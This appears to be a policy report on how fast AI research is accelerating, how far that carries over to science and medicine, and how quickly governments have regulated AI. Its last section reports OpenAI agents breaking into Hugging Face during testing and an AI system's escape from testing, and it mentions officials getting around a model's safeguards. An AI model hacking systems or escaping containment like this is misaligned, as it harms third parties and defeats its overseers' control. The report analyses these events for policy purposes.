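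By mid-August, OpenAI's research organisation was getting 3.1 eight-hour days of agent work for every day of human work. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* points out that this figure measures how much work people hand to agents, not how many researchers the agents could replace. Six hours spent on a dead end count as much as six hours that lead to a discovery. The spending figures are somewhat better evidence that the agents are useful. The median researcher used over $600 of AI a day at the prices OpenAI charges customers, and a company short of computing power would be unlikely to allow that if it got little in return. Researchers also ran more experiments than ever, although they had more computing power too. Agents did hardly any high-level planning.

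In *No need to panic about Anthropic’s new blog*, a reply to *When AI builds itself*, Marcus objects that Anthropic has shown only faster coding under human control. People do still set the goals, but the company's evidence also covers experiments, and the feedback loop can get stronger while people remain in charge of it. In the Jones model, it makes no difference whether research effort grows because AI replaces people or makes them more productive. Marcus argues more convincingly that further progress will take new ideas, not just optimised code, which would limit how far the loop can go.

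### Easy and difficult improvements

Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, turn this into a model. They compare an AI agent to a robot that picks apples quickly and cheaply but can reach only the lower branches. If a share λ of the apples is within its reach (this λ has nothing to do with the exponent in the Jones model), the share left on the tree is

λe^(−r_H x_H − r_A x_A) + (1 − λ)e^(−r_H x_H)

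where x_H and x_A are spending on humans and agents, and r_H and r_A are the rates at which they find apples. Suppose agents can reach 40 percent of the apples and find those ten times as fast as people do for the same money (r_A = 1 and r_H = 0.1).

| Spending | Left if only people pick | Left if only agents pick |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 75% |
| 2 | 82% | 65% |
| 5 | 61% | 60% |
| 10 | 37% | 60% |

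Agents are far ahead at first, but they run out of improvements they can find, and people overtake them. The agents' early lead in the first row therefore doesn't show that they can replace researchers. Running a second copy of the agent doesn't help, because it can find only the same improvements. Cunningham and Shetty estimate that in March 2026 agents could find improvements worth about a week of professional work before they got stuck, or about a month by another reading of the evidence.

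In the apple-picking model, each new generation of AI causes a one-time jump, after which progress returns to the human rate. Most other models of AI research assume that AI permanently speeds people up or replaces them. If companies release a new generation every few months, a series of jumps could look like smooth acceleration. The acceleration would sustain itself only if each doubling of the agents' time horizon yielded enough improvements to more than double the horizon of the next generation. That depends on how many fairly easy improvements nobody has found yet. If most of the remaining improvements are difficult, each new generation will find too few.

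Some evidence fits the model well. In a public competition to train a small version of GPT-2 as quickly as possible, contestants cut the time from 45 minutes to 1.4 minutes in 77 steps between May 2024 and spring 2026. They credited AI with helping in only four steps, all recent, and two of these saved about 1 percent each by replacing slow code with standard faster code. Muon, a new training method invented by people, saved 21 percent, and developers later used it to train some of the largest open models. When METR set an agent to work on the same problem in July 2026, the agent found improvements cheaply at first but made little further progress after spending a few thousand dollars. People could make further progress for about $2,500 per additional 1 percent.

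Agents have also found improvements that experts missed. The researcher Andrej Karpathy let one work for two days on training code that he had already tuned by hand. It tried about 700 changes and found about 20 that helped, which together cut the training time by about 11 percent. Google's AlphaEvolve sped up an important part of the code for training the company's Gemini models by 23 percent. These examples are consistent with the apple-picking model, which allows agents to improve on the best human work, but they show that people had missed many easy improvements.

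The METR result comes from a single run on one small problem, and agents are becoming able to solve harder problems. The model also leaves out two ways the feedback loop could be stronger: AI helps people make the harder discoveries, and a human discovery may open up new ones that agents can make. The same economist led the work on both this model and the calibration, so their shared conclusion that AI research is not yet self-sustaining is less reassuring than it would be if it came from independent groups.

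### How much faster is AI research now?

A loop that isn't self-sustaining can still speed up research considerably. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has estimated that human-led research at a single company improves algorithmic efficiency about fourfold a year. Hyperdimensional's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)* considers what might happen if companies had ten times as many researchers, most of them automated. If gains rose in proportion, efficiency would improve 40-fold a year. The essay finds that unlikely, because human researchers may already be finding most of the practical gains, and suggests the yearly gain might only double to eightfold or rise by a fifth to 4.8-fold.

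These outcomes differ less than they seem to, because efficiency gains multiply. A year of 40-fold improvement equals about 2.7 years of progress at the old rate, a year of eightfold improvement 1.5 years, and a year of 4.8-fold improvement less than 14 months. Even in the extreme case, efficiency would improve less than three times as fast as before, unless the better models raised the rate again.

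Estimates of how much AI has sped up AI research vary. Todd judged in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that AI had made researchers noticeably more productive, but probably not enough for a large acceleration. That was before Epoch AI had scored Mythos Preview. METR's October finding that Anthropic's pace on well-defined tasks had nearly doubled suggests a larger change than Naam's reading of OpenAI's data does. Both could be right, because agents improve fastest on tasks whose results a computer can check.

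METR's figure is the best evidence so far that AI research has sped up at a frontier company, but it does not show that the acceleration sustains itself. Computing power and staff have also been growing, and a one-time jump could double the pace for a while. To tell these explanations apart, outsiders would need to know how much each improvement in AI adds to research. A company could measure this by giving randomly chosen research teams an older or a newer model and comparing their progress. It could also publish how it divides research spending between staff, experiments and AI agents. Cunningham and his co-authors found almost no public data on what companies spend on the agents.

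## How far does this speed carry over to the rest of science and technology?

Most regulators are responsible for things like medicines, aircraft, banks and power stations. Faster AI research leaves them less time only if it also speeds up change in those fields. It may not, because a model can get much better at optimising computer code without getting any better at planning a clinical trial.

### Narrow and broad capability

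Cunningham and colleagues call the ability to improve AI algorithms "narrow" capability and the ability to do useful work across the economy "broad" capability. The feedback loop in AI research needs only narrow capability. If a model finds a faster way to train models, developers can use it to train the next one, even if neither model could run a warehouse.

Narrow capability can improve faster than broad capability because it is easier to train. A computer can measure within minutes whether new code runs faster, so developers can let a model try many times and reward the attempts that work. Nobody can score a hospital's new staff rota that quickly, and there is much less data on such work.

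In the model that Cunningham and colleagues use, AI research accelerates by itself if the combined strength of its feedback loops is above 1. The threshold for broad capability to accelerate is higher if broad capability becomes less responsive to better algorithms as they improve. Suppose the combined strength is 1.1, and each further 1 percent of algorithmic efficiency makes broad capability 0.2 percent less responsive to efficiency. The total for broad capability is then 1.1 − 0.2 = 0.9, which is below 1, so AI research would keep speeding up while AI's usefulness elsewhere grew more and more slowly.

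The two kinds of capability overlap in practice. An acceleration in AI research would probably extend to other work that computers can check, such as programming and much of mathematics. A narrow model might also discover a way to learn from very few examples, which would help with almost everything.

So far, the economic data are consistent with a wide gap between progress in AI and progress elsewhere. In a survey of more than 5,000 executives that Cunningham and colleagues cite, nine in ten reported that AI had not affected productivity or employment at their firm over the past three years. On average, the executives expected it to raise productivity by 1.4 percent over the next three. But the survey covers years when the tools were much weaker, and an executive might not notice a gain of 1 percent.

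### A century of progress in a decade

MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, argue that AI will probably produce as much technological progress in ten years as the past century's average pace would produce in a hundred. The ten years would begin soon after AI models could together do as much research as all human researchers. They think this will probably happen within two decades, and perhaps well within one.

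MacAskill and Moorhouse start from how fast AI research effort is growing. In 2025, the computing power behind the largest training runs was growing about 4.5-fold a year and algorithmic efficiency threefold, which multiply to more than tenfold. They assume that the number of AI researchers a given chip can run grows about as fast. The stock of chips for running models was growing 2.5-fold a year, so on this assumption the number of AI researchers that companies could run was growing about 25-fold a year (10 × 2.5). Human research effort grows by about 4 percent a year. AI's contribution starts small, so its growth adds little to total research effort at first, but once it matches the human contribution, the total should grow almost as fast as AI research effort.

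To find out how much research a century of progress requires, they use the Jones model with values for the whole economy, λ = 0.75 and β = 2.4. If research effort grows by 4 percent a year, technology then improves by

0.75 × 4% / 2.4 = 1.25% a year

Making it improve ten times as fast for a decade takes two increases in research effort:

1. Effort has to jump at once by a factor of 10^(1/0.75), or about 21.5, because additional researchers partly duplicate each other's work.
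2. Effort then has to grow by 40 percent a year instead of 4, because ideas keep getting harder to find. Over ten years, this is a factor of about 29.

Together they make a 620-fold increase. In the paper's conservative scenario, computing power for training doesn't grow, there is no feedback loop, and AI research effort grows only fivefold a year after matching human research effort. It would still grow about ten million-fold in a decade.

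This calculation counts only thinking, but research also needs laboratories, equipment and manual work. When MacAskill and Moorhouse add these, they give thinking 70 percent of the weight, roughly the share of research spending that goes to staff. If the physical inputs didn't grow at all, their formula would require about 7,400 times as much thinking, and they allow for 10,000 times. Ten million times as much is still far more than enough, so arguing that AI will grow somewhat more slowly than the paper expects does little to weaken its case.

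The formula is easier to attack, because it assumes that enough thinking can make up for any shortage of experiments. In a footnote, MacAskill and Moorhouse try a version in which each doubling of research effort adds only a fixed amount to the rate of progress. A ten-million-fold increase in effort then raises progress from 1.5 percent a year to 19.6 percent, about 13 times as fast. That is not far above the tenfold target, and it would be lower if this version included the growing difficulty of finding ideas. They concede that the case is no longer clear under this version.

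MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that AI researchers could respond to the shortage of experiments by reusing old data, replacing some experiments with simulations and planning the rest much more carefully. Companies would also have good reason to build more laboratories. They treat progress as an average across fields, so mathematics and computing could advance by a century even if medicine made no progress. They expect the largest gains in mathematics, computer science and computational biology, and smaller ones in drug development and high-energy physics.

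The point about averages is true but less helpful than it sounds, because a field that becomes very productive can shrink as a share of the economy, as American farming did in the twentieth century. Slow work in one field also often delays progress in another. A computer may design a better battery in a day, but somebody still has to build a factory to make it.

### AI as normal technology

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect AI's effects to take decades. They distinguish the invention of new methods, the development of products, and diffusion, in which individuals learn to use a product and then firms, professions and laws adapt to it. Each stage has its own limits on speed, and a better model removes few of them.

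One of the essay's examples is a tool from the software company Epic that predicts sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. It seemed accurate in the company's own tests but missed two thirds of cases when hospitals used it. Prospect's account of the essay also mentions self-driving cars, which have to cope with rare situations that developers did not foresee. In both cases, people discovered the problems only by using the system in the real world, which takes time and can't safely be sped up much.

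Electricity is the usual historical comparison. Factories gained little from electric motors at first, because owners just put a motor where the steam engine had been. The large gains came decades later, when owners rebuilt their factories around many small motors.

Narayanan and Kapoor say in their follow-up, *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), that AI's effects will be gradual even if its capabilities keep advancing rapidly, so high benchmark scores are not evidence against their thesis. They also think that AI could not escape most of the limits on the speed of its effects by improving its own design, since many of them lie in laws, organisations and the physical world. American air traffic control, for example, still runs on mid-twentieth-century technology, even though the reasons to change it are already clear. In a footnote, they concede that their thesis is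 more likely to be wrong if AI achieves recursive self-improvement.

They also claim that risks arise when people deploy AI, not when companies develop it. The Hugging Face breach is a counterexample, because it involved a model that OpenAI hadn't released. They could still be right that the benefits come slowly, but regulators should not assume that slow adoption also delays harm.

### Where the two sides disagree

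MacAskill and Moorhouse mainly predict what laboratories will know how to do, while Narayanan and Kapoor predict what societies will do with that knowledge. These predictions are partly compatible, because a century's worth of inventions could sit unused for years, but the two sides still disagree on three factual questions.

How fast people are adopting AI now depends on whether one counts users or hours of use. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) cites the first nationally representative American survey on generative AI, which found that the technology had spread faster than the personal computer or the internet at comparable stages. The same survey, from 2024, estimated that workers used it in only 0.5 to 3.5 percent of their working hours, a figure Narayanan uses in his slides for a World Bank conference. If AI saved a quarter of the time in those hours, productivity would rise by less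 than 1 percent.

Hours of use are more relevant to economic effects. ChatGPT reached 100 million users in two months, but Narayanan and Kapoor point out that it took roughly another year to add the next 100 million. Almost a year after OpenAI released models that reason at length before answering, fewer than 1 percent of ChatGPT's users chose them on a given day. Then GPT-5 began to select such models automatically, and their use rose sharply. This rise weakens the argument, because it shows that a small product change can sometimes remove a barrier almost at once.

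The two sides also disagree about whether more capable AI could overcome the barriers to its own adoption. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) describes the view that advanced systems could learn on the job and fit themselves into an organisation, as a good new employee does, so the history of electricity would be a poor guide. Opponents reply that regulatory approval, liability and infrastructure would delay adoption however capable the system was. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives the opponents some support. It reports that programmers widely adopted AI coding assistants within one to four years of release, whereas AI systems for health care that match human accuracy in research settings often need another three to five years for approval, integration and training. But no system with the abilities described in the first view has been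 available yet, so that view remains untested.

The most important disagreement for science is over whether thinking can replace experiments. If it can, as in MacAskill and Moorhouse's main formula, huge amounts of research by AI will produce fast progress almost everywhere. But if each project has steps that must happen in order and take a fixed time, more thinking soon stops speeding it up.

### A bottleneck example

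Suppose 60 percent of a two-year project is spent on work that AI makes ten times as fast. That work falls from 14.4 months to 1.4, while the other 9.6 months stay the same. The project finishes in 11 months, about 2.2 times as fast as before. If AI then makes the same work another ten times as fast, the project finishes only 1.3 months sooner.

The table shows how much faster a whole project gets, depending on how much of its duration AI can shorten.

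| Share of the duration AI can shorten | AI does that part 10 times as fast | 100 times as fast | Instantly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 1.4 times | 1.4 times | 1.4 times |
| 60% | 2.2 times | 2.5 times | 2.5 times |
| 90% | 5.3 times | 9.2 times | 10 times |
| 99% | 9.2 times | 50 times | 100 times |

A field could therefore fit a century into a decade in this way only if AI could speed up the work that takes up at least 90 percent of its projects' time. This seems unlikely for most fields that need laboratories or factories, without large changes in how people work. Researchers could, for instance, replace an animal study with a simulation, which would move the project to a lower row in the table.

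The example also covers only how long a single project takes. A laboratory with ten times as many good ideas could choose the best of them, and one with more money could test many at once, so discoveries might arrive more often even if each took nearly as long.

### Mathematics and software

Mathematics should be the easiest field for AI to speed up, because it needs no laboratory and a computer can check a proof written in a formal language. On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes 722 maths papers written by a model it has not released* (2026), they include a result about the Riemann zeta function and a proof of a special case of the Hodge conjecture, a famous unsolved problem.

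Many of the manuscripts came with proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. A specialist still has to check that the formal statement means what the paper claims, but that is usually much quicker than checking the proof. OpenAI warned that the results without formal proofs could contain errors. Human referees have to read those results, which often takes a year or more for a long paper.

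The number 722 therefore shows how fast the model can write mathematics rather than how much mathematics has advanced. The formal proofs are better evidence of progress, although a correct theorem can still be unimportant. Even so, the evidence from mathematics supports MacAskill and Moorhouse better than that from any other field, and it suggests that the time mathematicians have for reading will soon limit progress more than the time they have for proving.

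Software is also digital, but it needs users. Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by as much as 180 percent but software releases by only 30 percent, according to MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (2026). Downloads did not rise correspondingly. If coding is 2.8 times as fast and releases are 1.3 times as frequent, the bottleneck formula implies that coding was about 36 percent of the work behind a release. Testing, reviewing and deciding what to build would make up most of the rest.

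That calculation is crude, because 180 percent was the largest effect and more activity isn't the same as faster work. Some of the new code may be trivial, and some may reach users later. But Anthropic's trouble with human code review suggests the same kind of bottleneck. As Narayanan and Kapoor argue, AI often speeds up a part of the work that wasn't causing the delay.

These constraints apply much less to harmful software, because an attacker doesn't need a polished product or millions of downloads, and the victims don't have to choose to adopt anything. The slow growth in releases is therefore poor evidence about how much time a regulator has to prepare for cyberattacks, even though it is good evidence about the economic benefits of AI coding.

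### Biology and drug development

In September 2026 Anthropic announced that Claude had helped discover a novel enzyme system (Reuters, *Anthropic says Claude AI helped discover novel enzyme system*). But a group in Copenhagen told the New York Times that it had studied the system for four years and had shared its findings with Claude (*Did Anthropic's AI really make a scientific discovery on its own?*, 2026).

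The two accounts may be compatible, since Claude could have contributed an important idea after people had done years of groundwork. But if the Copenhagen group is right, the discovery doesn't show that AI can replace slow laboratory work. Even on Anthropic's account, a single discovery can't show how much faster biology has become, because nobody knows how long the group would have taken without Claude.

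AlphaFold, a Google DeepMind system that predicts the shapes of proteins, is a better example of thinking replacing experiments. MacAskill and Moorhouse note that it has predicted more than 200 million structures, and they estimate that finding these in the laboratory would have taken millions of researcher-years. They add that laboratory methods still reveal details that drug designers need. A protein's shape is also only one of many things drug designers have to know, and finding it was seldom the step that delayed a medicine.

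Clinical trials take most of the time needed to develop a new drug. Suppose discovery and laboratory work take five years, trials seven and the regulator's review one, for a total of 13 years. If AI makes the first five years ten times as fast, the drug still takes 8.5 years, so development is only about 1.5 times as fast.

Insilico Medicine used AI to choose a biological target and to design a drug for it, rentosertib, meant to treat a fatal scarring of the lungs. It had a candidate molecule by 2021, after about 18 months. In June 2025 it published a trial in which 71 patients took either the drug or a placebo for 12 weeks. Patients on the highest dose gained about 98 millilitres of lung capacity on average, while those on the placebo lost about 20. The result is promising, but the trial was far too small and short for approval, so the drug still needed larger trials four years after the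 company had its candidate molecule.

AI could also raise the share of drugs that succeed. About nine in ten drugs that enter clinical trials never reach patients, so doubling the success rate would yield twice as many medicines without shortening any trials. Early evidence that AI can improve the rate is mixed. In *How successful are AI-discovered drugs in clinical trials?* (2024), Jayatunga and colleagues found that 80 to 90 percent of AI-discovered molecules passed the first phase, which mainly tests safety, compared with well under 70 percent of drugs historically. Only about 40 percent passed the second phase, which tests whether a drug works. That is close to the usual rate, but the sample was only about ten molecules.

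*Why I think AI take off is relatively slow* blames the FDA, arguing that ten times as many good ideas for drugs would still have to get past the agency. This is partly right, though the FDA's own review usually takes about a year or less. The trials it requires take much longer, and no reform could remove all of that time, because researchers have to follow patients for two years to learn whether a drug prevents deaths over that period.

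The steps after design can go much faster when a government wants them to. Moderna designed its Covid-19 vaccine within about two days of the publication of the virus's genetic sequence in January 2020, so a faster computer could have saved at most two days on the design. The FDA authorized the vaccine that December. The companies and the government saved years by overlapping steps that normally follow one another and by making doses before anybody knew whether the vaccine worked.

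### How much warning regulators get

The same three-year rule would have to keep up with very different amounts of change in different fields. In a field moving ten times as fast as now, it would have to keep up with the equivalent of 30 years of progress at today's pace. In the two-year project above, the figure would be 6.5 years, and in the drug example, 4.6 years. MacAskill and Moorhouse illustrate the tenfold case by imagining that everything people developed from 1925 to 2025 had arrived in the ten years after 1925. In that scenario, about 200 days would have passed between the discovery of nuclear fission and the first test of an atomic bomb.

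Regulators need to know how soon a discovery could cause large-scale harm. The times in this table are rough judgments.

| Development | What has to happen before large-scale harm | Likely warning time |
|---|---|---|
| A new way to attack widely used software | Somebody runs the code | Hours to weeks |
| A new medicine for legal sale | Trials, approval and manufacture | Years |
| A new kind of robot | Factories, safety checks and purchases | Years |
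| A pathogen that somebody develops in secret | Laboratory work and production, but no approval | Months or more, possibly without any visible sign |

Governments get the least warning where the work is digital and the most where it needs factories, trials or approvals. A pathogen made to cause harm is an exception, because its maker would not seek FDA approval. The slow pace of drug development is therefore a poor guide to how long governments have to prepare for the misuse of biology, although the need for laboratory work still gives them some time.

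Approval rules themselves slow the release of new technology. A drug regulator gets years of warning mainly because a company can't legally sell a medicine until it has completed the trials. If a government relaxes the rules to get AI-designed medicines to patients sooner, it gives up some of that time. This may well be worth it, since patients also die while they wait, and schemes that approve some future changes in advance may reduce the trade-off. But a government that abolished approval because AI was moving so fast would lose one of the main things that helps it keep up.

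Approval can also become too slow if applications multiply, as they did for e-cigarettes. If AI lets companies produce ten times as many credible drug candidates, reviewers and trial patients will be in short supply, even though the regulator would know about each application well in advance. Hiring more staff would then help the regulator much more than writing rules faster.

The physical limits on progress may weaken too. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect AI eventually to produce cheap, skilful robots that could build factories and more robots without human labour. They compare the dexterity of general-purpose robots in 2025 to that of an extremely drunk person. They expect a fairly gradual start because people would have to build the first good robots. Governments would probably have some warning, since factories are large, use a lot of electricity and often need planning permission.

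## How quickly have governments responded to AI so far?

Governments have had several years to respond to general-purpose AI. OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, and within months politicians in most large countries were discussing how to regulate it. That date is a convenient starting point for comparing governments' responses, although regulatory lag began later for some problems, such as AI agents that break into computers on their own, which only later became a serious worry.

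| Government | Response | Date | Months after ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | Rules on generative AI services take effect | August 2023 | 8 |
| United States | Executive order makes developers report safety tests | October 2023 | 11 |
| European Union | Duties for general-purpose models begin to apply | August 2025 | 32 |
| California | SB 53 takes effect | January 2026 | 37 |
| European Union | The Commission can enforce the duties for general-purpose models | August 2026 | 44 |
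| New York | RAISE Act takes effect | January 2027 | 49 |
| United States | Congress passes a law on frontier AI | Not by early December 2026 | More than 48 |

Two governments acted within a year, but only China's rules are still in force.

### The European Union's AI Act

The European Commission proposed the AI Act on 21 April 2021, nineteen months before ChatGPT's release. The proposal sorted AI by use. It would ban a few practices, such as social scoring by governments, and put strict duties on "high-risk" uses, such as screening job applications or deciding who gets credit. Most other AI would face few new rules or none.

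This scheme suited software built for one task but fitted badly when a single model could draft contracts, tutor children and write malicious code. The member governments and the European Parliament therefore added rules for general-purpose models during the negotiations. Under their deal of December 2023, developers of all such models must document them, and developers of the most powerful ones have extra safety duties. The Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations is among the most powerful. The Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, a little over three years after the proposal.

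The EU might have done worse by moving faster. If it had finished the AI Act in eighteen months, the law would have passed just before ChatGPT's release with almost nothing about the models that matter most today, and legislators would then have had to amend it.

The Act applies in stages under Article 113. The duties for developers of general-purpose models began in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them or impose fines until 2 August 2026. Developers of models already on the market in August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. The delay in enforcement gave the Commission's new AI Office time to hire staff and gave companies time to get guidance. A code of practice explaining how to comply appeared only three weeks before the duties began. Many member states also missed the August 2025 deadline to name the authorities that would enforce other parts of the Act.

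The EU set the high-risk duties early and then postponed them. The duties were originally to start in August 2026 for uses such as hiring, and in August 2027 for AI in products that already need safety approval, such as medical devices. Companies would mostly show that they complied by following technical standards, but the European standards bodies missed their 2025 deadline for writing them. That November the Commission proposed a delay as part of a package called the Digital Omnibus. The resulting amendment moved the two dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, 79 and 87 months after the law was first proposed. The EU agreed on the postponement in less than nine months, less than a quarter of the time it took to make the law.

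Business groups had lobbied for the delay, but the missing standards were also a real obstacle. A duty to make a hiring system "accurate" is hard to follow or enforce if nobody has agreed how to measure accuracy. People harmed in the meantime, such as a job applicant whom a biased system rejects in early 2027, will have to rely on older laws about discrimination and data protection.

### China's narrower rules

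The Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, regulates one kind of AI service at a time, usually together with other ministries.

| Subject of the rules | Public draft | In force | Months between |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommendation algorithms | August 2021 | March 2022 | 6 |
| Synthetic images, voices and text | January 2022 | January 2023 | 11 |
| Generative AI services | April 2023 | August 2023 | 4 |
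| Labels on AI-generated content | September 2024 | September 2025 | 12 |
| Chatbots that imitate people | December 2025 | July 2026 | 7 |

The average is about eight months. This leaves out the work officials did before they published a draft, so it isn't comparable to GAO's average of four years for American rules, but it is still very fast.

The regulator can issue rules without a legislative vote and faces little risk of the courts blocking them. It also reuses its earlier work. The rules on recommendation algorithms created a register where companies file details of their systems, and the rules on generative AI use the same register.

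China's rules changed substantially even within four months. The April 2023 draft would have made companies guarantee that their training data was accurate. After companies and scholars objected, the final version required only effective measures to improve the data. It also exempted models that a company does not offer to the public in China. The exemption makes sense for rules that are mainly about what a chatbot may tell people, but it means the rules don't cover models that a company is still testing, like the one involved in the Hugging Face breach.

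China seems less exceptional when it tries to write a general law. The State Council, China's cabinet, put a comprehensive AI law on its legislative plan in 2023 and had not submitted a draft two years later. The short rules also have a political drawback. Those on generative AI require services to uphold "core socialist values", and a citizen who thinks this is censorship can't easily challenge it in court or in the press.

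### The American states

California needed two attempts to enact an AI safety law. In February 2024 state senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047, which would have required developers of the largest models to guard against catastrophic harm and keep the ability to shut the models down. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that September. Exactly a year later he signed SB 53, a milder bill by Wiener, which took effect on 1 January 2026, 23 months after the first bill was introduced.

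SB 53 requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework, follow it, and report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days. It probably passed partly because the leading companies had already promised to do most of what it requires.

New York's legislature passed the similar RAISE Act in June 2025. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December after negotiating changes that brought it closer to California's law, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. Developers will have 72 hours to report an incident. Illinois went further with SB 315, which will soon require frontier developers to hire independent auditors, as Ramzanali and Lenhart mention. (California will also begin to approve independent verifiers, under SB 813.)

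Colorado acted earlier than any of these states but later replaced its law. In May 2024 it passed a broad law against discrimination by AI systems, to start in February 2026. The legislature postponed the start to the end of June, and xAI and the Justice Department sued. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026) reports that on 14 May 2026, before any court had ruled, the governor signed a replacement based mainly on notifying people, so the original law never took effect.

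In Utah, the White House helped to stop a bill by Doug Fiefia that would have made large AI developers publish safety plans and report incidents within 15 days. The bill cleared a state House committee unanimously. In February 2026 the White House wrote to the state senate's majority leader that the bill was "unfixable", and it failed in the senate (Broadband Breakfast, *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'*, 2026).

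The federal government has repeatedly tried to limit state AI laws without passing one of its own. A 2025 budget bill included a ten-year moratorium on such laws, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 in July to remove it. That December President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and in March 2026 the White House asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard". The states kept legislating. A technology trade group counted 1,134 state AI bills in 2025, of which 131 became law, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). Most of them did not concern frontier AI.

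### Fast acts in Washington

A president can act much faster than Congress, but the next president can undo the action just as fast. In October 2023, President Biden signed the executive order *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), which, among other things, made developers of the most powerful models report their safety tests to the government. Trump revoked it less than fifteen months later, on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office.

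More than sixteen months later, Trump created a voluntary review in its place. PPC Land describes the reversal as a full circle. He had delayed an expected order in May because of concerns about regulation, according to Roll Call's *Executive order sets voluntary cyber reviews for advanced AI* (2026). *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, the order he signed on 2 June, gave agencies 60 days to design a framework for reviewing models with advanced hacking abilities. A developer can give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. An earlier draft asked for 90 days, according to Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026). The director of the National Security Agency uses a classified test to decide which models count. The order rules out using this framework to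 create a compulsory licence. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google welcomed the order, according to Fortune (2026).

The White House's AI framework was due by 1 August. On 9 September a group of advocates was still asking Trump to publish it, in Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026). It is reasonable to keep the test secret, because developers could otherwise train their models to do well on it, but the government could still publish the procedure. Unless it does, outsiders can't tell whether a particular model went through a review, or what happens when a model does badly.

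Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on Tuesday, 9 June. By that Friday, the US Commerce Department had directed it to cut off all foreign nationals, including those living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. Officials had reportedly found ways around the models' safeguards (Chow, 2026, *US blocks foreign access to Anthropic’s newest AI models over security risks*). Anthropic turned both models off for every customer instead of trying to sort them by nationality. According to National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, the directive was the first known US use of export controls on a particular frontier model.

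The binding restriction came three days after release, which is faster than any rulemaking. The Commerce Department could act because it already had legal authority over exports, much as the SEC already had authority over stock exchanges in 2010. But Anthropic disputed how serious the problem was and said it had received no detailed written support for the government's position. *Anthropic Restores Claude Mythos and Fable Access* (Zafar, 2026) reports that the department had lifted the controls by 1 July, still without explaining them. So the public can't judge whether the danger was real or whether anyone fixed it.

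Governments can act quickly without this much secrecy. In March 2023, four months after ChatGPT's release, Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing the data of people in Italy, and OpenAI blocked the service there. The authority also applied an older law to a new technology, but it published its order and named the articles of EU law it thought OpenAI had broken, so other companies could read its reasons. In April it listed the changes it wanted, and OpenAI restored the service about four weeks after blocking it. Commerce had a better reason for secrecy, since describing a way around safeguards could help people use it, but it could still have published the conditions for lifting the controls.

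On 29 September Trump and the leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Each company promised to:

1. monitor its models for dangerous abilities and behaviour, and make sure they do not hack into other systems in unintended ways;
2. have an internal team check that the monitoring works;
3. have an independent auditor or evaluator check it too;
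4. have an independent committee of its board oversee all this and receive the reports.

The accord is one page long and not legally enforceable, though Trump called it "morally binding", according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*. Microsoft's chief executive attended the meeting but did not sign. Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that the accord sets no common auditor or testing method. Under the accord, a company can choose its own evaluator and replace one whose conclusions it dislikes. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as pressing ahead, projecting optimism and self-policing.

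The voluntary accord may still lead to a law. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* quotes it as saying that "it may make sense" to turn its promises into law later. Six companies that already have auditors and board committees would find such a law easier to accept, but a voluntary accord can also give legislators a reason to wait.

Comparing the main measures shows what speed has cost.

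| Measure | Time taken | Binding? | Public rules or reasons? | Still in place in December 2026? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Export controls on Anthropic's models | 3 days from release | Yes | No | No, lifted within three weeks |
| Voluntary review under the June order | 60 days allowed for the framework | No | Not by 9 September | Yes |
| White House accord | 11 weeks from the Hugging Face breach | No | Yes | Yes |
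| Biden's executive order | 11 months from ChatGPT | Partly | Yes | No, revoked |
| SB 53 | 23 months from the first bill to taking effect | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| EU duties for general-purpose models | 63 months from the Act's proposal to enforcement | Yes | Yes | Yes |

None of the four measures from the White House and its agencies is both binding and still in place. China's rules on generative AI are, and they took effect only four months after the regulator released a draft, so a government can make durable rules quickly. But the Chinese regulator did not have to persuade a legislature or worry that an election would replace its superiors.

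### The incidents of summer 2026

The Hugging Face breach tested how quickly governments respond when something has already gone wrong.

| Event | Date in 2026 | Days since the breach began |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents break into Hugging Face | 11 to 13 July | 0 to 2 |
| Hugging Face announces the breach | 16 July | 5 |
| OpenAI finds that its agents were probably responsible | 20 July | 9 |
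| House members introduce the FRONTIER Act and cite an AI system's escape from testing | 23 July | 12 |
| Senator Josh Hawley opens an inquiry into OpenAI | Early September | About 60 |
| Companies promise in the White House accord to prevent unintended hacking | 29 September | 80 |
| Congress creates a binding duty to prevent such breaches | Not by 4 December | At least 146 |

The agents finished in two days, a week before OpenAI knew they were responsible. No legislature or agency could have intervened in that time. Only rules already in force could have prevented the breach, so the speed of the later response matters mainly for the next incident.

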